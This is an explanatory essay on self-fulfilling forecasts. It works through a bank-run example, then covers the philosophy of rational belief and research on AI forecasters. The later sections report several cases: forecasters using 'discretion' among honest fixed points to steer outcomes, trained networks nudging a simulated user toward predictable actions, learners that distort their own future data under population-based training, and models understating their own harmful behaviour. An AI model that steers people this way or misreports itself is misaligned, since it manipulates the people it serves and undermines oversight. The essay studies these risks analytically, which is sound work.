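Halving intervals doesn't work for a forecaster who must set many probabilities or parameters at once. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* measures the difficulty with a number ρ, which rises with the strength of the public's response and falls with the curvature of the loss function. For squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response, which is 1.245 for the bank. Retraining converges when ρ is below 1. The paper proves that when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete*. This means that a solution exists, but finding it is as hard as finding a Nash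 equilibrium in a general game, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

How far ρ can exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on the acceptable error, ε. The hardness proof covers values of ρ that exceed 1 by an amount proportional to ε, while an efficient algorithm exists if the excess is at most about ε⁴. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by retraining on the data from chosen models needs exponentially many rounds.

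These results concern a single model. Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by allowing mixtures of models, though the learner may then never settle on one. If the loss function curves strongly enough, their mixture's shortfall after T rounds is roughly proportional to (log T)/T, however strongly the public responds.

Another remedy is to force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss, but according to the complexity paper, this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper minimises its squared error plus a quarter of the squared distance between its forecast and 50%. Retraining then replaces p with (f(p) + 0.125)/1.25. This map has a slope below 1 everywhere, so retraining converges to 28.5% from every starting forecast. The true chance of a run at that forecast is 23.1%, so the penalty selects a unique forecast that is wrong by more than five percentage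 points. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for this kind of reason, since a penalised score no longer rewards honesty even for events that the forecast can't affect.

Several forecasters can also destabilise each other. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies forecasters who all retrain at once on outcomes that depend on everyone's forecasts, and shows that a stable point exists under a condition on what it calls the reflexivity matrix. Suppose two newspapers forecast congestion on a road, and each extra percentage point on either forecast lowers the chance of congestion by 0.4 points, because drivers stay away. If the stable forecast is 50% and both newspapers start at 60%, their errors shrink by a fifth each time they retrain. With a third newspaper of the same influence, the errors instead grow by a fifth each time, until all three forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%.

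Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that learning can produce chaotic forecasts, a worse result than alternation. Their forecasters adjust the weights of a linear model, and the outcome moves against the forecasts. The process converges if the learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, the forecasts can become chaotic if their total influence on the outcome is strong enough, so that two paths repeatedly come together and then separate. This can happen with a single forecaster even though the model has exactly one stable point, so a learner may not find a self-consistent forecast even when it is the only one.

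### Errors that never stop

So far, whether the process settles on 0.1 or 0.9 has depended on where it starts. *Stochastic stability* removes that dependence by assuming that learners keep making occasional errors. An unlikely series of errors can carry the process from one equilibrium to another, so it eventually visits all of them. The criterion selects the equilibrium where the process spends almost all its time as the errors become rare or small.

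Kandori, Mailath and Rob developed this idea for a finite population of players in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Peyton Young published a similar model the same year. In games with two players, two options and two strict symmetric equilibria, the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Take 100 hunters who meet in random pairs to play the stag hunt, where hunting stag is worthwhile only if more than 75% of the others do so. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 simultaneous errors are enough to turn the population to hare, while going back takes about 75. If errors are rare, 75 at once are far less likely than 25, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

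Unlike risk dominance, stochastic stability doesn't need a second player. It requires only a learning process that updates the forecast and errors that disturb it. But with only one forecaster, we can't select a forecast by counting how many players would have to err, as we did for the hunters.

Suppose the newspaper very occasionally makes an error, publishing a number chosen at random between 0 and 1, and then goes back to retraining. A single error can take it out of either basin. The random number lands above 0.6 with probability 0.4, which moves the newspaper out of the basin around 0.1, and below 0.6 with probability 0.6, which moves it out of the basin around 0.9. In the long run the newspaper therefore spends 60% of its time near 0.1 and 40% near 0.9, however rare the errors are. These shares equal the widths of the basins, so the errors don't select a single forecast.

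Small errors that accumulate do select one forecast. Suppose the newspaper moves a small part of the way towards f(p) each round, and a small random error of constant average size disturbs every step. To leave a basin, the errors have to push the forecast to 0.6 while learning keeps pulling it back. The pull at each point is the gap between f and the diagonal, so the total resistance is the area between them.

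From 0.1 to 0.6, write x = p − 0.1. The area is the integral of 1.5x(0.5 − x)(0.8 − x) as x runs from 0 to 0.5:

1.5 × (0.05 − 0.05417 + 0.01563) = 0.0172.

From 0.6 to 0.9, write y = p − 0.6. The area is the integral of 1.5y(y + 0.5)(0.3 − y) as y runs from 0 to 0.3:

1.5 × (0.00675 − 0.0018 − 0.00203) = 0.0044.

Leaving 0.1 requires overcoming almost four times as much resistance as leaving 0.9. The expected time before an escape grows exponentially with the area divided by the variance of the errors, so when the errors are small, the newspaper's forecast is near 0.1 almost all the time. This makes 0.1 the stochastically stable forecast if the size of the errors stays constant over time.

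### Who decides where the errors are large?

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, undermined the criterion by showing that the earlier models' selection depends on assuming that errors are about equally likely in every state. If error rates can vary with the state of the process, then any long-run pattern that is possible without errors can be approximated by some choice of small error rates. In particular, a suitable choice can select any strict equilibrium.

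For the bank, the comparison is between 0.0172 divided by the error variance below 0.6 and 0.0044 divided by the error variance above it. The result flips if the variance below 0.6 is more than about 3.9 times the variance above it, which means errors roughly twice as large. The learning process can even settle on 0.6. Suppose the newspaper publishes whole percentages, its occasional errors can land on any of them, and errors are far rarer at 60% than anywhere else. The newspaper will eventually publish 60% by accident and then stay there for a very long time.

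Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, answer Bergin and Lipman by modeling where mistakes come from. In their model, players can make mistakes less likely through effort, and they take more care where a mistake would lose them more. This makes mistakes rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium and restores the original selection. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result comes from the players' attention to payoff losses, not from the effort of taking care.

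This reply is reasonable for players whose mistakes bring a definite loss. For a forecaster, the loss from a mistake depends on the scoring rule. The quadratic rule penalizes an error of a given size equally at every forecast. If a forecaster took care in proportion to its losses, its errors under this rule would not vary with the forecast, and the learning process would settle on 0.1. The mirrored exponential rule penalizes errors more at low forecasts, so such a forecaster would err less there, which strengthens the case for 0.1.

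But a forecaster trained on single outcomes also makes errors because each day's outcome is random, and for these errors the same rule has the opposite effect. Each outcome moves the forecast in proportion to the curvature of G. Under the mirrored rule with K = 3, the curvature is 11 times larger at 0.1 than at 0.9, so random outcomes move low forecasts much more. For small learning rates, accounting for this reverses the comparison of areas, and 0.9 becomes the stochastically stable forecast. With the same source of error under the quadratic rule, 0.1 stays ahead by a factor of more than three. The scoring rule can therefore change which forecast is selected in the long run, even though it cannot change the basins, and the direction of the change depends on the kind of error the forecaster makes.

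### How long is the long run?

Even if everyone agreed on the errors, the selected forecast might take too long to appear. In the population of 100 hunters, suppose each errs independently 1% of the time and everyone readjusts after each round. The chance that at least 25 err in the same round is about 1 in 10^27, so a population that starts by hunting stag will in practice keep doing so.

The newspaper can move sooner, because its errors accumulate. Suppose it publishes daily, moves a tenth of the way towards f(p) each day, and makes a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A standard approximation for escape times gives:

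| Standard deviation of the daily error | Average time to leave 0.9 | Average time to leave 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 2,000 days | about 900,000 days |
| 1 point | about 1.4 million days | about 10^17 days |

With the larger errors, a newspaper that starts at 0.9 moves to the lower basin after five or six years on average and then stays there for about 2,500. Stochastic stability is then a fairly useful prediction. Halving the errors raises the average wait before the first move to nearly 4,000 years. As the errors shrink, the criterion selects 0.1 more decisively, but the move takes longer. A newspaper that makes only small errors and starts at 0.7 will, in practice, keep publishing forecasts close to 0.9 indefinitely.

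## Can a prior or a standard of rational belief single out one forecast?

A newspaper that knows the reaction function doesn't have to learn by trial and error, so its forecast need not depend on where it started or on a run of accidents. It could instead try to work out which of the three forecasts is most reasonable to believe. Philosophers have studied almost the same problem for beliefs that affect their own truth.

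### A belief that makes itself true

In "Leap", an example Hilary Greaves published in 2013, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm and wonders whether he can jump across. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success always equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. In the notation used for the bank, f(p) = p for every p, so every degree of belief is self-consistent.

*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) quotes Greaves as having conflicting intuitions. If Bob is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, his belief will perfectly match what happens, and no other degree of belief can do that. But any degree of belief will match his chance of success, which seems to be all anyone could ask of it.

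*Epistemic decision theory* treats degrees of belief as options and accuracy as the payoff. Suppose Bob measures inaccuracy by squared error. If he adopts a confidence of y, he succeeds with probability y and is off by 1 − y, or he fails with probability 1 − y and is off by y. His expected error is

y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y).

This is 0.21 at y = 0.7 and 0 at y = 0 and y = 1. Bob's confidence causes his success, so 0 and 1 are tied for best under both the causal and evidential versions of the theory.

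The evidential and causal versions give different verdicts if Bob's confidence is only a symptom, for example because a good night's sleep gives him both confidence and strong legs. The evidential verdict stays the same, but the causal version now treats Bob's chance as fixed, so he would rate whatever degree of belief he held as the best one to hold.

The newspaper's forecast does cause withdrawals, so the two versions agree again for the bank. Under squared error, both recommend a forecast of 1, which maximises the score. This forecast would be peculiar to believe, because a newspaper certain of a run would also know that its certainty left a 5.4% chance of no run.

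### Should anyone choose beliefs for their effects?

In Greaves's best-known example, Emily can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each comes out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten comes out with probability 0.5, and her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that the grass is empty, all ten will come out. She is then completely wrong about one child and exactly right about ten, for a total error of 1. Greaves concluded that, under any theory based on accuracy alone, Emily should convince herself that the grass is empty.

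Konek and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a state of belief with the act of adopting it. Actions are good when they make the world fit our wishes, whereas beliefs are good when they fit the world. They illustrate the difference with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes.

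This gives two ways to rate a degree of belief. Bob can rate the act of adopting it, using the chances that would result from adopting it, or he can rate it as a state, using what he now takes the chances to be. If he is 0.7 confident of success, his chance of success is 0.7. At that chance, a belief of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21, and certainty of success has an expected error of 0.30. So Bob should prefer the state he is in, although adopting certainty would have been the more accurate act. Konek and Levinstein count a person as epistemically irrational only if that person prefers, or ought to prefer, some other state of belief. On this standard, every degree of belief is rational in Leap, but Emily must believe that the child she can see is there.

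For the bank, the standard permits the same three self-consistent forecasts as Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, and it doesn't single out one of them. Its defenders don't expect it to, since they describe it as a guide to where to be or not to be, not to what to do. They also accept that some situations allow no rational belief at all, such as the case of the bank whose regulator steps in at 50%.

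Another limit is that a standard of rational belief restricts what a forecaster publishes only if the forecaster has to publish what it believes. Publishing a number is an act, so a newspaper could print 100% while privately believing 94.6% without violating any rule about belief.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, object that Greaves counts Emily's accuracy on only eleven propositions. These generate 2,048 complete descriptions of who is outdoors, and Emily's belief that the grass is empty commits her to being certain of a false one. When they score her on all of them, taking the bribe makes her slightly more than twice as inaccurate. Their objection seems right about Emily, but it can't help the newspaper, which forecasts a single event and has no neglected propositions to count.

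They also suggest a rule for credences, or degrees of belief: "Right now, have the credences that best track the truth!" The rule considers only a belief's own accuracy, not any accuracy the belief later causes. A newspaper that followed it would be consequence-blind, so the rule doesn't favour one honest forecast over another.

Selim Berker holds that a belief's effects on the accuracy of other beliefs are irrelevant to whether it is justified. His view rules out Emily's bribe but doesn't obviously cover the bank, where the forecast affects its own accuracy. Richard Pettigrew accepts the bribe and explains away the intuition against it as a useful rule of thumb that fails in strange cases.

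Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, defends a position between these, on which a belief's effects on its own quality count but its effects on other beliefs don't. Part of the argument is that if you may believe something, you must still be permitted to believe it once you do.

If a good forecast is one that matches the chances, this test again leaves 10%, 60% and 90%, the only forecasts that are still right after the newspaper prints them. If a good forecast is one that comes close to the actual outcome, the best forecast is 100%, even after it is printed. But that forecast is dishonest, because the chance would then be below 100%. Believing what would be best therefore doesn't single out an honest forecast under either definition.

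### Does evidence fix a single rational belief?

If three different forecasts are all rational on the same evidence, then the thesis that epistemologists call *uniqueness* is false. *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* (Ross 2021) defines uniqueness as the thesis that people with the same total evidence can't all be ideally rational if they hold different attitudes to the same proposition. Those who reject it are called permissivists.

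Self-fulfilling beliefs are a natural test of uniqueness. Roth uses a case from William James, in which a climber stuck on a precipice will make the jump if he believes he can and will fail if he believes he can't. Either belief would be true, and Roth considers both permissible. Kopec (2015) also attacks uniqueness in *A Counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis*. In *Another Argument Against Uniqueness*, Raleigh (2016) proposes that, roughly, you are permitted to hold a belief if you know it would be true if you held it. Raleigh extends this principle to degrees of belief, which the bank case requires.

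One reply from defenders of uniqueness is that epistemic rationality concerns truths that don't depend on what we think, so its standards don't apply to the climber. If so, they don't apply to the newspaper either, and can't single out a forecast for it to print.

Another reply is that the evidence differs with the belief. Konek and Levinstein assume that people know their own degrees of belief, so a climber who believes he will succeed has evidence that a doubtful climber lacks. Similarly, a newspaper that has printed 10% has different evidence from one that has printed 90%, and each has exactly one rational belief about the run. This preserves uniqueness, but only after the newspaper has printed its forecast. Before that, the evidence is the same whichever forecast it will print, so the thesis doesn't determine what to print.

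Ross argues that four of five published counterexamples fail and slightly modifies uniqueness to accommodate the fifth. Tal and Silva consider the same problem for evidentialism, the view that we may believe all and only what fits our evidence. They describe self-fulfilling beliefs as cases where we seem to lack reason to hold any one belief over another, and they explore a knowledge-sensitive version of evidentialism.

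For the bank, permissivism means that two newspapers could study identical banks with separate readers, print 10% and 90%, and both reason flawlessly. The second bank's depositors might object to the forecast, but not on the grounds that their newspaper had misjudged the evidence. Uniqueness means that at most one of the newspapers is rational. But the evidence here is f, and f makes each of the three forecasts exactly right. So a believer in uniqueness needs a further principle to favour one of them, and the usual candidates are rules for choosing a prior.

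### Maximum entropy

The *entropy* of a forecast measures how uncertain the outcome is under that forecast. For a yes-or-no event it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of the honest score under the logarithmic rule. Under the principle of maximum entropy, you choose the most uncertain distribution compatible with what you know. For the bank, the entropies are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325, so the principle selects 0.6.

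The principle is ordinarily justified because it keeps you from assuming things without evidence. If all you know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5, you have no reason to expect more sixes than fives. But the newspaper does have relevant evidence, because it knows that printing 10% would make the chance 10%. If it prints 60%, the uncertainty it reports is a result of its own forecast.

Maximum entropy can also be defended as cautious. When the candidates for the true probability form an unbroken range, the forecast in that range with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case expected loss under the logarithmic rule. For the range from 0.1 to 0.9, that forecast is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.693 whatever the true probability is. A forecast of 0.6 would have an expected loss of 0.876 if the true probability were 0.1. But 0.5 isn't self-consistent, and a newspaper that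 knows f has no uncertainty about the true probability to guard against.

The selection of 0.6 also depends on how finely the newspaper describes the outcomes. Suppose the bank has four branches, and the newspaper also forecasts where the queue will start if there is a run, with each branch equally likely. This adds p × ln 4 to the entropy. Forecasting instead which branch will be busiest if there is no run, again with equal chances, adds (1 − p) × ln 4.

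| Entropy when the newspaper distinguishes | At 0.1 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or no run | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| Four kinds of run, or no run | 0.464 | 1.505 | 1.573 |
| A run, or four kinds of quiet day | 1.573 | 1.228 | 0.464 |

The same principle therefore selects 0.6, 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the detail about branches, which has no effect on whether there is a run. A defender could fix a reference distribution and choose the self-consistent forecast closest to it. That removes the dependence on detail, but the reference distribution is a prior that somebody has to choose.

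Maximum entropy also conflicts with the other criteria. No strictly proper scoring rule gives 0.6 the highest honest score, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. A newspaper that prints 0.6 once will still be exactly right, but anyone who favours 0.6 for its entropy needs to explain why a forecaster should want the event to be hard to predict.

### Simplicity

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and a simplicity prior makes this precise by giving more weight to whatever has a shorter description. Written as decimals, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are equally short. Other notations break the tie:

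| Notation | First forecast | Second forecast | Third forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fraction | 1/10 | 3/5 | 9/10 |
| Odds on a run | 1/9 | 3/2 | 9 |
| Odds against a run | 9 | 2/3 | 1/9 |

The rule favours 0.6 if forecasts are expressed as fractions, 0.9 if expressed as odds on a run, and 0.1 if expressed as odds against a run. A bookmaker and a statistician could therefore both follow the rule and publish different forecasts.

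The standard answer to this complaint is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, which enough data will outweigh. That answer works when the hypotheses disagree about the data. But each of the bank's three forecasts will fit the outcomes that follow it, so more data won't outweigh the fixed amount, and the choice of language will still determine which forecast is favored.

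Simplicity might still be useful as a convention. If several newspapers wanted to print the same forecast without consulting each other, the simplest one in a shared notation would be an obvious choice. But they would be choosing it because the others follow the same convention, not because it is the most reasonable belief about the bank.

### The baseline

Entropy and simplicity use no fact about the bank beyond f. The baseline, which is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, is an additional fact, because two banks with the same f can have different baselines. If the newspaper starts from a baseline of 40%, works through the steps of retraining privately and prints only the last number, it prints 10%. From any baseline above 60%, it would print 90%.

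This is the most attractive of the three rules. Its baseline doesn't depend on the forecaster's tastes or on notation, and it is natural to start with what would have happened without a forecast and then allow for the effect of announcing one.

The choice of procedure still matters. If the aim is to disturb the world as little as possible, the newspaper should print the self-consistent forecast nearest to the baseline. For a baseline of 40%, that is 60%, which is 20 points away, whereas iteration leads to 10%, which is 30 points away. Iteration and the nearest-forecast rule disagree for every baseline between 35% and 75%, except 60% itself. Iteration is also very sensitive to small errors when the baseline is near 60%. A baseline of 59% leads to a forecast of 10%, and a baseline of 61% leads to 90%, so a two-point error in the baseline, which describes a world that nobody will observe, can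 change the forecast by 80 points.

"Printing nothing" is also ambiguous. If readers expect a forecast every morning, a blank space might alarm them, and the chance of a run might be 65%. In a town that had never had such forecasts, it might be 20%. The 65% baseline selects 0.9 and the 20% baseline selects 0.1. Rubi and Johannes describe a proposal to hide a small random share of an oracle's predictions until the outcome is known and to train the oracle only on those cases. Hiding forecasts this way would let the newspaper measure a baseline, but only for readers who are used to forecasts and didn't get one that day.

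A second forecaster makes the problem harder. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies, each with an oracle that predicts semiconductor prices as though nobody will see its own answer, while knowing that people will see the other's. The only equilibrium predictions are then fixed points. If two newspapers have the same readers and one prints 90%, the other's baseline may already be 90%, whereas it would have been 10% if the first had printed 10%.

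### Why Bayesian updating doesn't settle it

A Bayesian forecaster updates a prior on evidence, and the forecaster's own report is evidence about the run. But conditioning on a report of p gives f(p), the probability the newspaper should assign to a run after that report. The newspaper already knew this for every possible report, so conditioning doesn't determine which report it should make.

To get a single number before reporting, the newspaper needs a prior over its own reports. Suppose it gives 10%, 60% and 90% a third each. The overall chance of a run is then (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 53.3%. If it prints 53.3%, the chance becomes 51.7%, and it has printed a number that its prior ruled out. A newspaper that knows it will print its overall probability can avoid both problems only by being certain in advance that it will print a particular self-consistent forecast. There are three such priors,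 one for each self-consistent forecast, so choosing a prior means choosing a forecast.

Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a fixed prior or a simpler oracle's output replaced its own. This stops the regress and gives a unique answer, but they note that it leaves open which prior or simpler oracle to use. For the bank, a prior spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a forecast of 48.9%. Once readers see that forecast, the chance of a run is 46.2%, so the forecast is 2.7 percentage points too high. A prior that is certain of 10% gives an accurate forecast, but only because someone built 10% into the prior.

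Outcomes often won't correct a bad prior. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) explains that a self-fulfilling prediction can rest on a mistake and still come true, so nothing reveals the error. In one example, software predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols there and record more crime, so the prediction comes true even if the underlying amount of crime hasn't changed.

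The same thing can happen to a perfectly Bayesian newspaper. Suppose the reaction function really is f, but the newspaper gives a 9% chance to the hypothesis that the bank is fragile and has a 90% chance of a run whatever anyone prints. Its averaged reaction function is

0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91f(p).

This has only one fixed point, at 0.9, so the newspaper prints 90%. Both hypotheses then predict a run with probability 0.9, so the outcome is not evidence for either one. The newspaper's doubt stays at 9%, even after a thousand similar banks.

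A second newspaper in the same position might give a 4% chance to the hypothesis that the bank is solid, with a 10% chance of a run whatever anyone prints. Its only self-consistent forecast is 10%, and its doubt never changes either. Both newspapers update correctly and have perfectly calibrated records. To discover its mistake, the first newspaper would have to publish a forecast it expected to be wrong, such as 10%, which by its own calculation would lead to a 17% chance of a run.

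## Could a forecaster select by preferences of its own, and would its record show it?

If accuracy and evidence don't favor any one of 10%, 60% and 90%, even a weak preference of the forecaster's can determine which it announces. A newspaper whose owner had money in a competing bank could print 90% and be exactly right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to steer the world towards a particular outcome. The two often conflict, because steering usually means announcing something false. But when several forecasts are self-consistent, a forecaster can steer the outcome to some extent by choosing among them, and still be honest.

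### How much influence is free?

A forecaster can choose among k self-consistent forecasts without losing accuracy, and its choice can convey up to log₂(k) bits per question, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The bank has three such forecasts, so the limit is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. Over ten such banks, the forecaster can choose from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of honest forecasts, which is nearly 16 bits. It conveys less if it uses some forecasts more often than others. Under the quadratic rule, 60% scores 0.3 less than the other two, so a forecaster that cares about its score would choose only between those two and convey at most one bit per bank.

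Only part of this shows up in what happens to the bank, because the forecast only shifts the odds of a run. Someone who sees whether there was a run, but not the forecast, learns at most 0.53 bits about the forecaster's choice. The number of bits doesn't measure how much the choice matters. If a newspaper follows one policy for a thousand separate banks, a one-bit choice determines whether about 100 or about 900 of them suffer runs.

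*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* calls this freedom discretion, and warns that a capable system could use it to steer towards outcomes it prefers. Forecasters could use it in different ways. One that prefers predictable worlds would reject 60% and be indifferent between 10% and 90%. One with a preference about outcomes would print 90% if it wanted runs and 10% if it didn't. A third might have no aim and, out of habit, print the first self-consistent forecast its search finds, which is 10% if the search works upwards from zero.

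Rubi and Johannes think that a forecaster that considers one question at a time would most likely give either the first self-consistent forecast it finds or the one with the highest expected accuracy. In their example, forecasts of 80% and 30% for the same event are both self-consistent. A forecaster that maximises its expected score gives 80%, which scores 0.68 under the quadratic rule, against 0.58 for 30%. One that only reports its estimates truthfully has no preference between the two and needs another way to choose.

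They also conjecture that fixed points will tend to look good to the people who hear them, since people usually won't act as forecast if the forecast says their actions will end badly. They acknowledge that this fails when each person does better by joining in. The bank is an example, because a depositor who reads "90%" and stays out of the queue may lose everything.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published a short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, which learns to predict anything it is asked about. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its output towards what it has observed, which might lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy or might cycle without settling. Other characters have other theories,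 and Demski intended none of the theories in the story to be entirely right.

The story started an argument about whether a machine must know about itself to produce self-fulfilling forecasts. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such forecasts wouldn't arise by default. A learning algorithm's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic, but the algorithm would treat it like any other object. Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will stay overvalued, realises that the column would make investors sell, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. That check is an extra step, and a machine that only predicts has no reason to carry it out.

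Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a machine that predicts a world containing itself needs both machinery for making predictions and a model of that machinery. Training favours simple models, and using the same machinery for both is simpler, so he argued that the machine would come to identify itself with the thing in its model. Maxwell replied that a compression program doesn't get better at compressing its own source code just because it "already knows about itself".

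Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found what seems to be the source of the disagreement. Maxwell was thinking of a machine trained on a fixed set of past cases, where its predictions can't affect the outcomes it is graded on. Finnveden was thinking of a machine that predicts the future during training and is then graded on what happens. That kind of training favours versions whose predictions come true, including versions that look for fixed points.

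Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, then described three routes to a fixed point that need no self-awareness:

- The machine believes that some predictor is always right, and revises its account of the future until that predictor's forecast and the outcome agree.
- The machine simulates a predictor that simulates another, and so on, until the innermost simulation crashes. Each layer outwards then allows for the reaction to the one inside it.
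- People keep asking the same question, and the machine learns each time what it said before.

The last route is the same as repeated retraining. The second can be calculated for the bank. Suppose readers would react to a crashed system as they do to a forecast of 50%. With two layers around the crash, the newspaper prints 44.6%, and with twelve it prints 10.3%. So the result can depend on the machine's computing power, which isn't a preference. Maxwell was less sure of the first route, and conceded in a comment that it wouldn't necessarily end at a fixed point.

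The winning entry for Maxwell's prize, by a commenter called Bunthut, shows how a machine could behave as if it had a preference. Suppose the machine has a crude model of itself, in which it always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. To predict what will happen after it speaks, it works out which forecast that is, then announces it, and the forecast comes true. In the bank example, a system that believes it always prints the self-consistent forecast with the most runs will expect to print 90%. It therefore prints 90%, which confirms its belief. The effect on depositors is the same as if the system preferred runs, even though it has no such preference.

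In comments, Demski distinguishes systems that explicitly search for fixed points from systems that stumble into them, a distinction that matters more here than self-awareness. A system that searches has to pick a fixed point, even if only at random, and any aim it has could influence that choice, whereas a system that stumbles into one never makes the choice. Demski also points out that the line is blurred. If someone tends to do whatever the machine predicts, the machine learns the pattern, its predictions make the person's behavior more regular, and the two settle into a fixed point that neither was looking for.

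### What training on the past leaves open

Rubi and Johannes explain why training a forecaster only on past events doesn't determine how it will behave once people read its forecasts. The training data contain no cases where a forecast affected the outcome, so very different policies can fit the data equally well.

The bank makes this concrete. Suppose that nobody published forecasts in the past, and that 40% of similar banks suffered runs. The reaction function was then flat at 40%, so every policy in the table would have given 40% for every past case. They come apart when the newspaper starts to publish:

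| Policy learned from past data | Forecast it prints | True chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Report the chance if nobody published a forecast | 40% | 35.5% |
| Start from that chance and correct privately until the number settles | 10% | 10% |
| Report the self-consistent forecast nearest to that chance | 60% | 60% |
| Report the self-consistent forecast with the most runs | 90% | 90% |
| Report whatever has the highest expected quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% |

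Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect truthful reporting. Both a truthful forecaster and a score-maximiser have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser must then also calculate what to report. On past data that extra calculation doesn't improve the score, so training may favour the simpler policy. This is a fair argument against the last row, but a weaker one for choosing among the three rows above it, whose policies are all truthful and differ only in how they break the tie.

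Rubi Hudson returned to the question in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which lists four ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to. It might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Something other than ordinary training might select it, such as commercial competition between forecasting systems. It might generalise badly from historical data, or its developers might build it by a method that doesn't follow gradients.

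Hudson also trained small networks to predict which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, while a simulated user chose actions based on the predictions. Without a countermeasure, the networks became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate across all the actions, because they were influencing the user towards predictable ones. The user's results also stopped improving earlier. But Hudson had deliberately let the training signal pass through the user's choice, so the experiment shows what happens when a forecaster has an incentive to influence the user, but not how often one trained on the past would later discover that incentive.

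### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training method could make a learner start responding to an incentive it had not responded to before. Their "unit tests" were tiny environments in which a learner could improve its results either as intended or by changing its own future data.

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore give up some accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

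Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. Many learners now made the distorted prediction, although the measure of success had not changed and nobody had given them a preference about the future. Larger populations and more frequent copying made the behaviour more common.

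The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should always have defected. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also did so without a population. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which made the current reward higher. Its estimates wrongly credited that higher reward to the current move.

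They also simulated a news recommender, whose choice of articles changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the audience faster. Only learners with accuracy above about 60% changed the audience more under population-based training than under ordinary training, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't find the incentive.

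These experiments used very small models, and none offered a choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. But they show that a preference for predictable worlds can come from the selection process. If someone kept copying the bank forecasters with the best quadratic scores, those that forecast 60% would disappear. The learners in the unit tests gave up immediate accuracy or reward, whereas a forecaster gives up no accuracy by moving from one honest forecast to another. Weaker selection pressure might therefore be enough to produce the preference in a forecaster.

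### Have language models been tested?

A search of recent preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gives a language model several self-consistent forecasts and records which one it selects. This is surprising, because a basic version would be easy to run. An experimenter could give a model the bank's reaction function and ask what the newspaper should print.

In the closest experiment, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between a model's description of itself and its behaviour averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28,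 so their self-predictions seemed to reflect a general theory of AI systems rather than special knowledge of themselves.

This gives Maxwell's side of the Predict-O-Matic argument some support, though the evaluations didn't test whether a model would account for its effect on a forecast. It also means that asking a language model how it would choose between fixed points is a poor way to find out. Models rated their own harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower, on average, than a generic AI agent's.

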